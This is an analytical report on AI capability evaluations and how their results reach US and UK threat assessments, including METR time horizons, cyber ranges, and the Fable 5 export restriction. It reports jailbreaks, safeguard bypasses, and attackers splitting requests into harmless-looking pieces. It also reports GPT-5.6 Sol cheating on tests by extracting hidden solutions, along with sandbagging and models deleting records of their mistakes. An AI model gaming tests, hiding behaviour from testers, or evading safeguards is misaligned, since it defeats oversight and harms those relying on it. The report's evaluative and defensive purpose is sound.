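| Source | Danger put first | Adversary | Is AI itself a threat? | Time span for AI | Evidence offered |
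|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| U.S. Intelligence Community, March 2025 | China's bid for AI leadership | China and Russia | Not in the chapters on China and Russia | 2030 for China's aim | Chinese firms' strengths, chip production, influence campaign of 2024 |
| U.S. Intelligence Community, March 2026 | Loss of US leadership | China | Only indirectly, as a need for human control | "The coming years"; 2030 for China's aim | Use in recent wars, with none named |
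| ODNI, Gabbard's statement, March 2026 | Faster cyber attacks | Unnamed hackers; China as competitor | Yes, as a possibility | None for cyber attacks; 2030 for China's aim | Extortion case of August 2025 |
| McCallum, October 2025 | No ranking | Terrorists and hostile states | Yes, as a future risk | "The years ahead" | General statements about current misuse |
| McCallum, October 2026, as reported by LBC | Bioweapons | Terrorists, including those with little skill | Yes, as a potential risk | None quoted | Terrorists caught trying to use AI, without details |

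## How technical evaluations measure dangerous capability

Public institutes, independent evaluators and developers have produced many test results, but national assessments of AI have rarely cited them. Testers use a few designs. The quickest mainly show what a model knows. The slowest come closer to what an intelligence analyst needs, but they may take so long that developers release a newer model before the test ends.

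### Question sets

Testers write a set of questions with agreed answers, put them to the model and compare its share of correct answers with that of human experts. Some biology questions test knowledge of dangerous organisms. Others describe a laboratory procedure containing a mistake and ask the model to find it. Shanghai AI Lab used both kinds in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) and also recorded whether models refused to give hazardous information.

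A high score shows that the model has the relevant knowledge, but not that someone could put its answers into practice, which also takes equipment, materials and practical skill. A low score can be more informative, because a model that cannot spot a mistake in a procedure is unlikely to guide a beginner through it.

Exams also stop being informative once models do very well. AISI's tests had reached that stage in some areas by December 2025. That month, the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* stated that AI systems were outperforming PhD-level researchers on scientific knowledge.

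### Agent tasks and cyber ranges

In an agent task, the model has to do something on a computer. METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, California, explains its procedure in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. The testers first connect the model to a scaffold, software that gives it tools and returns the result of each action. They adjust the scaffold on a small set of practice tasks to get the best performance they can, a step called elicitation. The model then makes six separate attempts at each task in a larger set, within limits on time and on how much text it may process. A program marks each attempt as a pass or a fail, and human reviewers check any that look like cheating. The process takes at least one to two weeks.

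Many hacking tests use "capture the flag" exercises, in which the model must break into a server and find a hidden piece of text. Version 1.5 of *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu et al., 2026) uses these exercises to estimate uplift, or how much a model helps a human attacker, on the grounds that they test the separate skills an attacker needs. The exercises are indirect evidence of uplift at best, because the model works alone rather than helping a person.

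A cyber range, such as those AISI uses, is a simulated network that the model has to attack from start to finish. It must find a way in, move from machine to machine and reach a target, and the testers record how far it gets. Liu and colleagues argue that judging autonomous attacks requires tests of the whole sequence, including how a model adapts to defences. A success shows that the model can complete that attack on that network, but if nobody was defending the network, it does not show whether a real security team would have caught the intruder.

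### Trials with people

Uplift studies compare people who have access to an AI model with people who do not. Everyone attempts the same harmless task. In a controlled trial, researchers assign access at random, because the most able or determined participants might otherwise choose to use the model, which would make it look more helpful than it is.

The number of participants also matters. In a hypothetical trial with 60 people in each group, 12 succeed without the model and 18 succeed with it. The estimated uplift is 10 percentage points, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about −5 to +25 points. The result is therefore consistent both with a model that has no effect and with one that more than doubles the success rate. Recruiting more people would narrow the interval, but this is expensive if each person needs weeks in a laboratory.

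### Safeguards and unprompted behaviour

In safeguard testing, specialists called red-teamers pose as malicious users and try to get the model to help them. They record how much time and skill this takes, and whether the help is useful. A general method of getting round a model's safety rules is called a universal jailbreak. The time AISI's red-teamers needed to find one rose from minutes to several hours between two generations of models, roughly a 40-fold increase, according to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology. They still found a way past the safeguards of every system they tested.

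Safeguards that take more hours to bypass will put off casual users, but a patient group can keep trying for longer than the testers did, or learn the method from someone else. If red-teamers find no way past the safeguards, that shows only that one team failed in the time it had.

Other tests check whether a model misbehaves without being asked to. Testers give it an ordinary job in which breaking a rule would help, for example by letting it delete the record of its own mistake. They run the scenario many times with small changes and review what the model did and, where they can, its reasoning. Such a test can show that a behaviour occurs, but the rate is harder to generalise to other situations because the testers designed the scenario to be tempting.

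### The time horizon

Scores from different sets of agent tasks are hard to compare, since 70% on easy tasks may be less impressive than 30% on hard ones. METR proposed a common scale in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which measures a task's length by how long it takes a skilled person. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time. The horizon measures difficulty rather than the model's working time, which is usually several times shorter than a person's.

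METR measures a task's length by timing professionals and taking the geometric mean of their successful attempts. If one person needs one hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours long. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that 29% of the tasks have no usable times, and that METR relies on an expert's estimate for those.

It then fits a curve relating the length of a task, *t*, to the model's probability of success, *p*:

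p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(ln h − ln t)))

Here *h* is the 50% time horizon and β measures how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. An equivalent form uses the odds of success:

p / (1 − p) = (h / t)^β

When *t* equals *h*, the odds are even and *p* is 50%. Setting *p* to 80% gives the 80% horizon:

t₈₀ = h × (1/4)^(1/β)

Suppose a hypothetical model completes 80% of half-hour tasks, 50% of two-hour tasks and 20% of eight-hour tasks. A curve with *h* = 2 hours and β = 1 passes through all three points, so the 50% horizon is two hours and the 80% horizon is 2 × 1/4 = 0.5 hours. Real results are more scattered, and METR chooses the values of *h* and β that make the observed passes and failures most probable.

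Two models with the same 50% horizon can differ greatly in reliability. If β were 0.5, the invented model's 80% horizon would be only 2 × (1/4)² = 0.125 hours, or seven and a half minutes. METR put the 50% horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours and its 80% horizon at just over one hour.

The success rate that matters depends on the user. METR's January 2026 note on the limits of its method points out that some work is worth automating only if the success rate is at least 98%. A criminal who can try again after each failure may accept 50%, unless a failed attempt alerts the victim. METR cannot estimate a 99% horizon because it would need about 300 very varied tasks at each length, with almost none of them faulty.

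To find how fast horizons are growing, METR plots them against release dates on a logarithmic scale and fits a straight line. It keeps only models that set a new record, as it explains in *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025). Suppose the invented model had two predecessors, released 12 and 6 months earlier, with horizons of 15 and 30 minutes. Counting from 15 minutes, the three models are at zero, one and three doublings. The best-fitting line through those points rises by 0.25 doublings a month, so the doubling time is

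1 / 0.25 = 4 months.

METR's error bars on time horizons have historically been about a factor of two in each direction. If the newest model's true horizon were one hour, the doubling time would be six months, and if it were four hours, the doubling time would be three months. Over two years, the horizon would grow 16-fold at the first rate and 256-fold at the second. A real fit uses more models than this example, so an error in one of them matters less.

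### Where METR's scale runs out

METR (2026) enlarged its task set from 170 to 228 tasks in January. The new set has 31 tasks that would take a person eight hours or more, but METR had timed people on only five of those and estimated how long the rest would take. None is longer than 30 hours. The time horizon for Claude Opus 4.5 was 320 minutes, with a 95% interval from 170 to 729 minutes.

The choice of tasks also affects the trend. For models released since 2023, the doubling time was 165 days on the old task set and 131 days on the new one, although the two calculations did not include exactly the same models. For models released since 2024, it was 89 days on the new set. Over the whole period since 2019, it remained about seven months.

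Statistical choices matter more as models approach the end of the scale. In a March 2026 note, METR reported a correction that lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%. Oddly, it also found that Claude Opus 4.6's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9 when the analyst changed its results so that it passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. The model's occasional failures on easy tasks had flattened the curve and moved its midpoint towards longer tasks, where there were few results to constrain it. Errors in the human times probably inflate the longest horizons as well. METR's best guess was that correcting them would cut frontier models' 50% horizons by about 30%, but the effect could be anywhere from no change to a 60% cut.

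Nguyen and Fithian reanalysed METR's data and found that tasks lasting between 2 and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. They did not dispute that horizons have grown exponentially.

By February 2026, METR (2026) described the enlarged set as nearly saturated, meaning the best models could complete almost all of it. In May it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. METR's June 2026 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol produced three very different results because the model often cheated, for instance by extracting hidden code that contained the expected solution.

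| How METR treated the cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure (its standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | None given |

METR considered none of these figures robust. Its conclusion that the model was not far ahead of its rivals relied instead on other test scores that OpenAI supplied and on the long-term trend, which makes it closer to an analyst's judgement than to a measurement.

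METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) in November. The update includes much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays MIT Technology Review's reporting. In one task, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of them useful. Longer tasks let METR measure higher levels of capability, but they also make it more dependent on estimates of how long people would take.

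### Errors in both directions

Some errors make a model look less capable than it is. The most common worry is weak elicitation, since a hostile user may find a better scaffold or spend more on computing than the testers did. The test software may also affect the result. When METR ran the same tasks in two systems, GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, had a horizon of 9.2 minutes in one and 6.0 in the other, although the error bars overlapped. Faulty tasks can understate ability by marking correct answers wrong, or overstate it by leaving a shortcut open. METR removed 15 tasks and changed 53 in its January revision, mostly because of problems like these.

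A model may also recognise that it is being tested and deliberately underperform, which researchers call sandbagging, or behave better than it would in normal use. A test that finds no problem is therefore hard to interpret. METR saw GPT-5.6 Sol reasoning about the test environment. The model misbehaved openly, which METR found somewhat reassuring because it suggested that OpenAI would notice worse behaviour too. If a later model misbehaved much less, METR would worry that it had learned to avoid detection.

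Other errors make a model look more dangerous than it is. One is contamination, which occurs when a model has seen the test questions or answers during training. About 15% of METR's tasks are public, and removing them cut Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon by about 40%, from 12 hours to a little over seven. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained the model on these tasks, and METR suspected that the model was good at the kind of task that was public.

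Tests can also overstate danger when they include no defenders or when the model's safeguards are switched off. Testing without safeguards is reasonable if the concern is someone who steals the model, or who downloads one and removes its protections, but it overstates what an ordinary customer of a well-protected service could do. OpenAI gave METR both the finished GPT-5.6 Sol and a version without safeguards, so testers could examine both cases.

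Test tasks are also tidier than real work. Ramez Naam, a critic of AI forecasts, argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that automatic marking favours clear-cut tasks. OpenAI's data partly support this. *Research acceleration* (2026) estimated that in October 2026 the company's agents completed 46% of real research tasks needing two to four hours of human work, and 35% of those needing four to eight. On METR's tasks, even the lowest estimate of GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon was 11.3 hours.

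The comparison is rough because the tasks, and probably the models, differ. METR also measures a task's length by how long it takes a newcomer, and someone already familiar with the work would be faster. This may be less of a problem for hacking than for research, because an attacker usually finds out quickly whether a break-in has worked.

### A framework that includes the attacker

All these tests focus on the model, or on a model and a volunteer. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), work on frontier AI has paid less systematic attention to deployment context as a source of risk. Shanghai AI Laboratory, a Chinese research institute, and Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety, tried to address this in the *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, first published in 2025. Their method considers the deployment environment, the threat source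 and the enabling capability together.

In the earlier example of the water company, the environment would be a network that connects office computers to the pumps. The threat source would be the ransomware gang, and the enabling capability would be the model's skill at moving through that network.

The framework uses this analysis to set red lines, which are outcomes that nobody should accept, and yellow lines, which are concrete threat scenarios that could lead to those outcomes. Models in the green zone can be released routinely with monitoring. Those in the yellow zone need stronger safeguards and controlled release. If a model is in the red zone, its development or deployment must stop.

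When Shanghai AI Lab applied the method to 18 models in July 2025, it placed none in the red zone. No model crossed the yellow line for cyber attack, but most did for persuasion and manipulation. Developers have since released much stronger models, so these placements are out of date.

The framework covers roughly the same factors as a threat assessment, since a threat source is much like an actor and a deployment environment includes the actor's opportunities. However, the published tests provide evidence mainly about capability. For biological and chemical risks, the Shanghai researchers could not rule out that most models belonged in the yellow zone, and wrote that they would need detailed threat modelling to say more. They did not rate collusion between AI agents, because capability alone was not enough to judge it.

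The February 2026 version, by Liu and colleagues, improved the environments in which models were studied. It tested models in 32 simulated cyber environments and followed AI agents on Moltbook, a social network for such agents, but did not update the biological and chemical tests. In November 2026 Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI also produced a framework for models that anyone can download (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, 2026). Developers have little control over where people use such models.

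The zones guide a developer's decision about whether to release a model. They do not give the probability of an attack within a stated period, which a minister would want to know. A model gets one colour for each kind of test, regardless of who might use it. To judge the threat from a model rated yellow, an analyst would still need evidence about who has it and what they intend to do with it.

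## How test results reach the people who write threat assessments

A test result can change a threat assessment only if the testers get the model in time and someone passes their findings to analysts who can combine them with secret intelligence. Britain and the United States have both set up official channels for this, and in both countries developers supply unreleased models voluntarily. In Britain, a civilian institute tests the models and an intelligence service helps to interpret the results. In the United States, the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications and protects government networks, has begun both to test models for cyber-attack capabilities and to interpret the results.

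### From AISI to MI5

AISI is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, so its testers work outside the intelligence services. Developers give it some of their models before release, and it tests what the models can do and how well their safeguards work. For example, AISI helped test the safeguards on Anthropic's Fable 5 in the weeks before its launch in June 2026, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

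A developer that learns of a weakness before launch can fix it or delay the release, but the government needs to know whether the weakness matters to any real adversary.

AITAC, the new centre at MI5, should help to answer that by combining AISI's expertise with that of the NCSC and the National Crime Agency. According to Elbalad, McCallum also wants it to prevent the confusion departments cause when they issue conflicting assessments and messages.

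Such a conflict could arise if AISI told science ministers that a new model can attack a simulated company network from start to finish, while the NCSC told security ministers that fully automated attacks remain unlikely. Both could be right, because AISI would be describing what a model can do and the NCSC what attackers are likely to do. A minister who heard only one statement could easily draw the wrong conclusion. A joint assessment should explain how the two fit together, although it could hide a real disagreement if the centre's staff cared too much about agreeing.

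Ministers still decide how to respond. They might press a developer to strengthen its safeguards, pay for better defences in hospitals or ask Parliament for new powers.

The British route depends on developers' goodwill, since no law requires them to give AISI a model before release. AISI can download and test openly available Chinese models, but it cannot examine an unreleased model if the company refuses. Because of secrecy, outsiders will rarely be able to tell whether an AISI result changed one of AITAC's judgements.

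### CAISI and its predecessor

President Biden's National Security Memorandum of October 2024 set out a more formal route for test results in the United States. It made the US AI Safety Institute, in the Commerce Department, the government's main contact with developers for voluntary testing. The NSA was to develop classified testing of cyber capabilities, and the Department of Energy was to do the same for nuclear and radiological risks. The institute was to report its findings to the president through the national security adviser at least once a year.

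The memorandum followed from Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump rescinded on his first day in office in January 2025, as the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) recounts. His administration kept the institute but renamed it CAISI that June. Its main work has changed little and still covers cyber attacks and biological and chemical weapons, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*.

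CAISI inherited 2024 access agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. In May 2026 it added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models* reported that the new agreements allow testing in classified environments.

Developers often supply versions of their models with weaker safeguards or none, so that testers can see what the underlying model can do. Specialists from other agencies can take part through the TRAINS Taskforce, which CAISI convenes, according to NewsGhana's *US Government to Test Google, Microsoft and xAI Models Before Launch*. Security officials can therefore see results first-hand instead of waiting for a report. The public usually learns much less. The Congressional Research Service notes that the earlier agreements with Anthropic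 and OpenAI did not provide for public transparency about the tests.

CAISI has been more open about Chinese models. In September 2025 it published an evaluation of DeepSeek's models. When testers used a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Agents built on the DeepSeek model were also, on average, 12 times as likely as those built on the American models to obey malicious instructions planted to divert them from their task.

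These results can affect whether agencies and companies use Chinese models, and they are relevant to the American intelligence community's concern with leadership in AI. They are stronger evidence about safeguards than about danger, because a model that agrees to a harmful request may still give useless help. CAISI may also be biased, because it belongs to a department that promotes American technology. But DeepSeek lets anyone download its models, so other researchers can check the findings without asking the company's permission.

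CAISI's position is weak. Congress has not given it permanent legal standing, and its director replaced Collin Burns, who lost the job within four days. White House officials had worried about Burns's ties to Anthropic, where he had worked, although he had given up his shares in the company. The government will probably face this difficulty again, because many of the people best able to test frontier models have worked for the companies that make them.

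### Executive Order 14409

On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an order that gave the intelligence agencies a larger role. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gave officials 60 days to develop a "classified benchmarking process" for the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models. The Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which protects civilian networks, share the task.

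They must also set the level of capability at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director makes that decision after consulting CISA's director and White House advisers. As Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) points out, this puts an intelligence agency in charge instead of a civilian body such as NIST. This arrangement shortens the route from test results to analysts, because the NSA already collects intelligence on foreign hackers.

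The same officials had to design a voluntary framework with three parts:

- Developers can ask the government whether a model they are building meets the definition.
- They can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to "other trusted partners".
- They can work with the government to choose which partners get the model early, so that those partners can improve the security of critical infrastructure.

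In the order's text, the 30 days come before release to trusted partners, though some press accounts described them as a period before public release. If a developer lets selected companies use a model for a month before selling it to everyone, the government could have it for up to two months before the public does. An earlier draft allowed 90 days, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. Thirty days is short for serious testing, since METR needs at least one to two weeks to measure a single model's time horizon.

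The NSA can benchmark any model it can obtain, including one already on sale, but the order gives it no power to demand an unreleased one. The order also states that nothing in the relevant section authorises mandatory licensing or approval before release. Breaking Defense (2026) observed that developers cannot opt out of the NSA's oversight, even though the framework is voluntary, but this is true only for models the NSA can obtain.

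A finding under the order can affect who gets a model first and which software flaws defenders repair first. The Treasury has to form a clearinghouse, in voluntary cooperation with industry, to find and check flaws and coordinate repairs. CISA has to help bodies such as rural hospitals and community banks get defensive tools, including covered models where appropriate. These measures all concern cyber security, so a finding that a model could help someone make a pathogen would have to go through another channel, such as CAISI.

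The Congressional Research Service warned that the voluntary framework would leave gaps if major developers refused to take part, if officials defined covered models too narrowly or if the review was too short to find the risks. It also noted that the order provides no new money and that the resources for the technical work are unclear.

Staff may be scarcer than money. The order calls for more hiring through the US Tech Force, a federal recruitment programme. Six months after the programme's launch, it had hired only ten people, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). Not all of them would have tested AI models, but the figure suggests that the government hires technical specialists slowly. Specialists who also hold the security clearance for classified testing are even harder to find.

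### A secret standard

Constantin (2026), in *The White House says its AI framework is done*, reported that the White House met its 1 August deadline for the framework but would not disclose its contents, who had seen it or when companies would start to use it. *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (CBS News, 2026) reported that it was still unpublished on 10 September. By then, federal agencies had also been sued amid allegations that the framework could be used to hide corruption, according to *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* (Hale, 2026).

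There are good reasons to keep some details of the tests secret. Developers could train a model on test questions they had seen, and a description of the tests might reveal what the NSA knows about attacking networks. Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* adds that the tests mainly give the government early knowledge of what is coming, which it would want to keep private. The column also cites a Politico report that the vetting would cover only the leading American products and exempt cheaper software.

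These reasons apply much more to the test methods than to the threshold. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, points out that export-control rules have for decades included public thresholds, such as encryption key length, while officials kept their assessment methods classified. The government could likewise publish the level of hacking ability that triggers a review without publishing the test tasks. If the threshold stays secret, a developer cannot work out in advance whether its model will be reviewed, and outsiders cannot tell whether officials treat rival companies alike.

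### The restriction on Mythos 5 and Fable 5

Ten days after Trump signed the order, his administration restricted two models by a different route. In April 2026 Anthropic had released Mythos, a model exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws, to 12 American companies and then to a wider group. On 9 June it launched two versions of a successor. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to vetted partners, while Fable 5 was the same model with strong safeguards and was meant for general use.

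Government testers had already examined Fable 5. Anthropic said that its own teams, private firms, the US government and AISI had together spent thousands of hours trying to break the safeguards, and that nobody had found a universal jailbreak. A source close to the company told Axios that it had also notified the government of the launch several times and met no objection (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026).

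Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, then found a way past some of Fable 5's safeguards. Its researchers got the model to identify several software flaws and write code showing how to exploit one of them. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reported that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned this to White House officials on 11 June during a call about something else. The officials sent him to the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and the two spoke the same day. At least five other companies called senior officials, according to Axios.

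The government told Anthropic the next day that it had 90 minutes to withdraw both models. That evening the Commerce Department sent an "is-informed" letter, which notifies a company that it needs a licence for a particular export. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) called the step unprecedented. The licence requirement covered access by any foreign person anywhere, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it shut both models down for everyone.

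The two sides gave very different accounts of that day. A senior White House official told Politico that the controls were "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us", according to IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*. Anthropic replied that the letter gave no details of the security concern, and that officials had offered only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak.

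The technical dispute was about marginal risk. If weaker models could do what Amazon had made Fable 5 do, the jailbreak gave attackers nothing new. Anthropic tested this and published the results in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Three less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws. Every model Anthropic tried could also write the demonstration code, even its own small Claude Haiku 4.5.

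Anthropic said that its classifiers, smaller AI systems that screen requests and answers, deliberately block many harmless requests as a safety margin. It believed Amazon's technique had only got answers to harmless requests of this kind. Anthropic had a strong commercial reason to reach that conclusion, but some outsiders agreed. Anthropic had shown Amazon's report to Katie Moussouris, a security specialist, who told Axios that the researchers had asked questions that ordinary defenders would ask. Nearly 80 security executives and experts asked the government to lift the controls. According to Fortune (2026), they argued that AI had been finding flaws and writing working exploits at superhuman levels since the previous year.

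These arguments are a stronger response to the claim about Amazon's technique than to the officials' wider worry. An administration official told Axios that other models were not national-security threats because they did not exceed the level Mythos had set. If Fable 5 was more capable than its rivals, even a minor bypass of its safeguards might be a reason to look for a more serious one, and tests of the known technique could not rule one out. But officials were reportedly demanding safeguards that nobody could bypass, and many AI security experts say no developer can provide them.

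Officials may have had other reasons. The NSA was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out, according to a Washington Post report that Herrera and Nolan cite. Anthropic had added about 50 organisations to a list of Mythos users that the government had approved. One was a South Korean telecoms company that officials suspected of links to China. Anthropic was also in a bitter dispute with the Pentagon over military use of its models.

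Classified tests may also have influenced the restriction. Defence Industry Europe's *U.S. limits access to advanced Anthropic AI models*, drawing on The Economist, reported that Mythos 5 had penetrated NSA systems in controlled tests. If that account is accurate, officials had seen much stronger evidence than Amazon's report, and outside experts were judging the decision without that evidence. But the account is second-hand and does not establish that the tests led to the restriction.

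The government began lifting the restriction on 26 June, when it let about 100 organisations use Mythos 5 again, according to Nextgov's *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models* (2026). It lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote in a letter that Anthropic had agreed to "proactively detect and address security risks", according to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026), which cites the Financial Times. Anthropic also agreed to coordinate future launches with the government and report malicious use, according to Steptoe's *The Weekly Inference*.

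Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases but also refused more harmless requests. Anthropic said that CAISI's researchers had tested the old and new safeguards and found both extraordinarily strong. If so, the government's own testers thought well of the old safeguards, even though their weakness was the supposed reason for the restriction.

Weeks of testing by CAISI, AISI and others seem to have carried less weight than a company's report that reached a cabinet minister by telephone. A quick warning from industry can be valuable, but nobody has published an assessment of which attackers would have gained from the jailbreak or how much. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) called the administration's approach volatile. The White House also asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6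 to approved partners. According to Gold's *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (2026), OpenAI said it did not want this to become the long-term default.

Anthropic has since begun work with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a common scale for scoring jailbreaks. The draft scores how much a jailbreak adds to what an attacker could do with existing tools, how many kinds of attack it allows, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack and how easily others could discover it. It would have helped in June, because officials and Anthropic could at least have argued about the same four scores.

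The case also shows how much the government depends on developers. Nextgov reported that the NSA was using Mythos 5 and lost access when Anthropic complied with the letter. Anthropic has since promised government testers earlier access, staff to work beside them and computing power for their research. This should produce better tests, but the testers will rely on the company they are testing for much of what they need.

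### A route outside the intelligence system

Governments can also learn about test results from the *International AI Safety Report*, which the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs. Its writers review published research, including evaluations by developers, institutes and universities, and judge how strong the evidence is, but they do not run tests themselves. More than 100 independent experts contribute to the report, and over 30 countries and international organisations nominate members of an advisory panel. AISI provides the secretariat.

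Anyone can read the published report, so it reaches ministers in countries that have no testing institute and no access to American or British intelligence. Analysts can also compare it with their secret sources. It contains no policy recommendations, and its findings are more likely to change what a government considers plausible than to stop the release of a particular model.

The report avoids the problem of security clearance but still depends on developers, who decide which of their own results to publish. It is also slow. The 2026 edition appeared in February, two months before Anthropic released Mythos to its first partners. Shorter updates appear between editions, but a minister deciding what to do about a newly launched model would usually have to rely on AISI, CAISI, the NSA or the developer.

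## Cyber attack: official warnings and test results

Official judgements and test results are easiest to compare for cyber attacks. The NCSC has published forecasts with probability terms and end dates, AISI has tested successive models on hacking tasks, and governments and companies have reported attacks that involved AI.

### What the NCSC expected

In January 2024 the NCSC expected AI to strengthen familiar methods such as phishing, in which attackers send deceptive messages to steal passwords or install malware. In May 2025 it still expected better versions of existing attacks rather than new kinds. The table lists the main forecasts, the probability yardstick term used for each, and the status of each in early December 2026.

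| Published | Forecast | Term | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | AI will increase the volume and impact of attacks over two years | Almost certain | Still open: incident counts conflict, and AI's part in them is unknown |
| January 2024 | Attackers will achieve more advanced uses of AI before 2025 | Unlikely | Borne out, as far as public evidence shows |
| May 2025 | AI will add to intrusions by improving existing techniques, not by creating new routes of attack | Highly likely | Borne out in attacks so far, though models have devised new techniques in tests |
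| May 2025 | More states and other groups will gain AI-enabled intrusion tools | Highly likely | Borne out: several such tools are free to download |
| May 2025 | Someone will develop fully automated, end-to-end advanced attacks by 2027 | Unlikely | Overtaken in tests, still open for real attackers |
| May 2025 | Attackers will take even less time to exploit newly disclosed flaws | Almost certain | Still open, for want of a published measurement |
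| May 2025 | Critical systems will become more vulnerable to advanced attackers by 2027 if defences lag | Realistic possibility | Still open |

The 2024 assessment also estimated how much AI would help three groups of attackers at each stage of an attack. The NCSC expected "significant uplift" only for unskilled hackers writing deceptive messages. For lateral movement (spreading from machine to machine inside a network), it expected minimal uplift for states and organised criminals and none for unskilled hackers. It said such work would still need human expertise in the near term.

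This forecast covered the two years to January 2026. In AISI's tests, a model first took over a whole simulated company network in April 2026, three months after that period ended.

The 2025 assessment has proved less accurate. It predicted that skilled attackers would "need to remain in the loop" until 2027, and that in the near term only highly capable states would be able to use AI's full potential in advanced operations. It correctly called it "highly likely" that the biggest change would come from AI's help in finding and exploiting software flaws. It also warned that "technical surprise is likely", which was a reason to treat its other forecasts as provisional.

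### The espionage campaign of September 2025

Within four months, new evidence cast doubt on the forecast that people would remain in the loop. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that hackers had used Claude Code, its coding agent, to run a largely automated campaign against several technology firms and government agencies that September. Homeland Security News Wire's *AI-enabled Intrusions* (2025), a collection of analyses by the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI) and outside contributors, reports that human operators did as little as 10% to 20% of the work.

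If skilled labour is what limits the number of operations a group can run, those shares imply that the same people could run between

1 / 0.20 = 5 and 1 / 0.10 = 10

times as many. The NCSC's forecast was still correct, because people directed the campaign, but they had much less left to do.

Anthropic said with "high confidence" that the hackers were a Chinese state-sponsored group. According to Homeland Security News Wire, Anthropic did not reveal how it had detected the intrusion or why it attributed the attack to China. Outsiders therefore have to take this attribution largely on trust. The evidence that AI did most of the work is probably stronger, since Anthropic could examine what its own agent had done.

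Jason Van der Schyff, an ASPI fellow, argued that the campaign depended more on its operators than on an unusually powerful model. The operators appear to have split their activity into small, harmless-looking requests, so the model lacked the context to recognise an attack. A test of the model's hacking skill would not have predicted this, because the operators' advantage was knowing how to get past its safeguards.

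### The tests of spring 2026

AISI's hardest short hacking exercises are its expert-level "capture the flag" tasks. No model could complete any of them before April 2025, a month before the NCSC published its second assessment. A year later Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed 73% of them, according to a summary of AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026).

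Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* gives the conditions behind AISI's February estimate that models' cyber time horizons double every 4.7 months. The estimate covers the period since reasoning models appeared in late 2024 and describes tasks that models complete 80% of the time when limited to 2.5 million tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write. AISI later found that raising this limit changes both what a model can do and how fast the frontier appears to move. Still, AISI calculated that METR's separate tests of software tasks imply a similar doubling time of 4.2 months since late 2024.

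To test longer attacks, AISI built The Last Ones, a cyber range that simulates a corporate network. An attack on it has 32 steps, from reconnaissance to control of the whole network, and AISI estimated that it would take a person about 20 hours.

In April 2026 Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the range. AISI reported that it finished in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model. In May a newer version of Mythos Preview finished in 6 of 10 attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reported AISI's view that the gains were not limited to one family of models.

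The rise from three successes to six could be chance. With only ten attempts each, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 11% to 60% for the earlier result and from 31% to 83% for the later one. Results on another range, Cooling Tower, are better evidence of progress. No model had solved it before, and the newer Mythos Preview completed it in 3 of 10 attempts, according to AISI.

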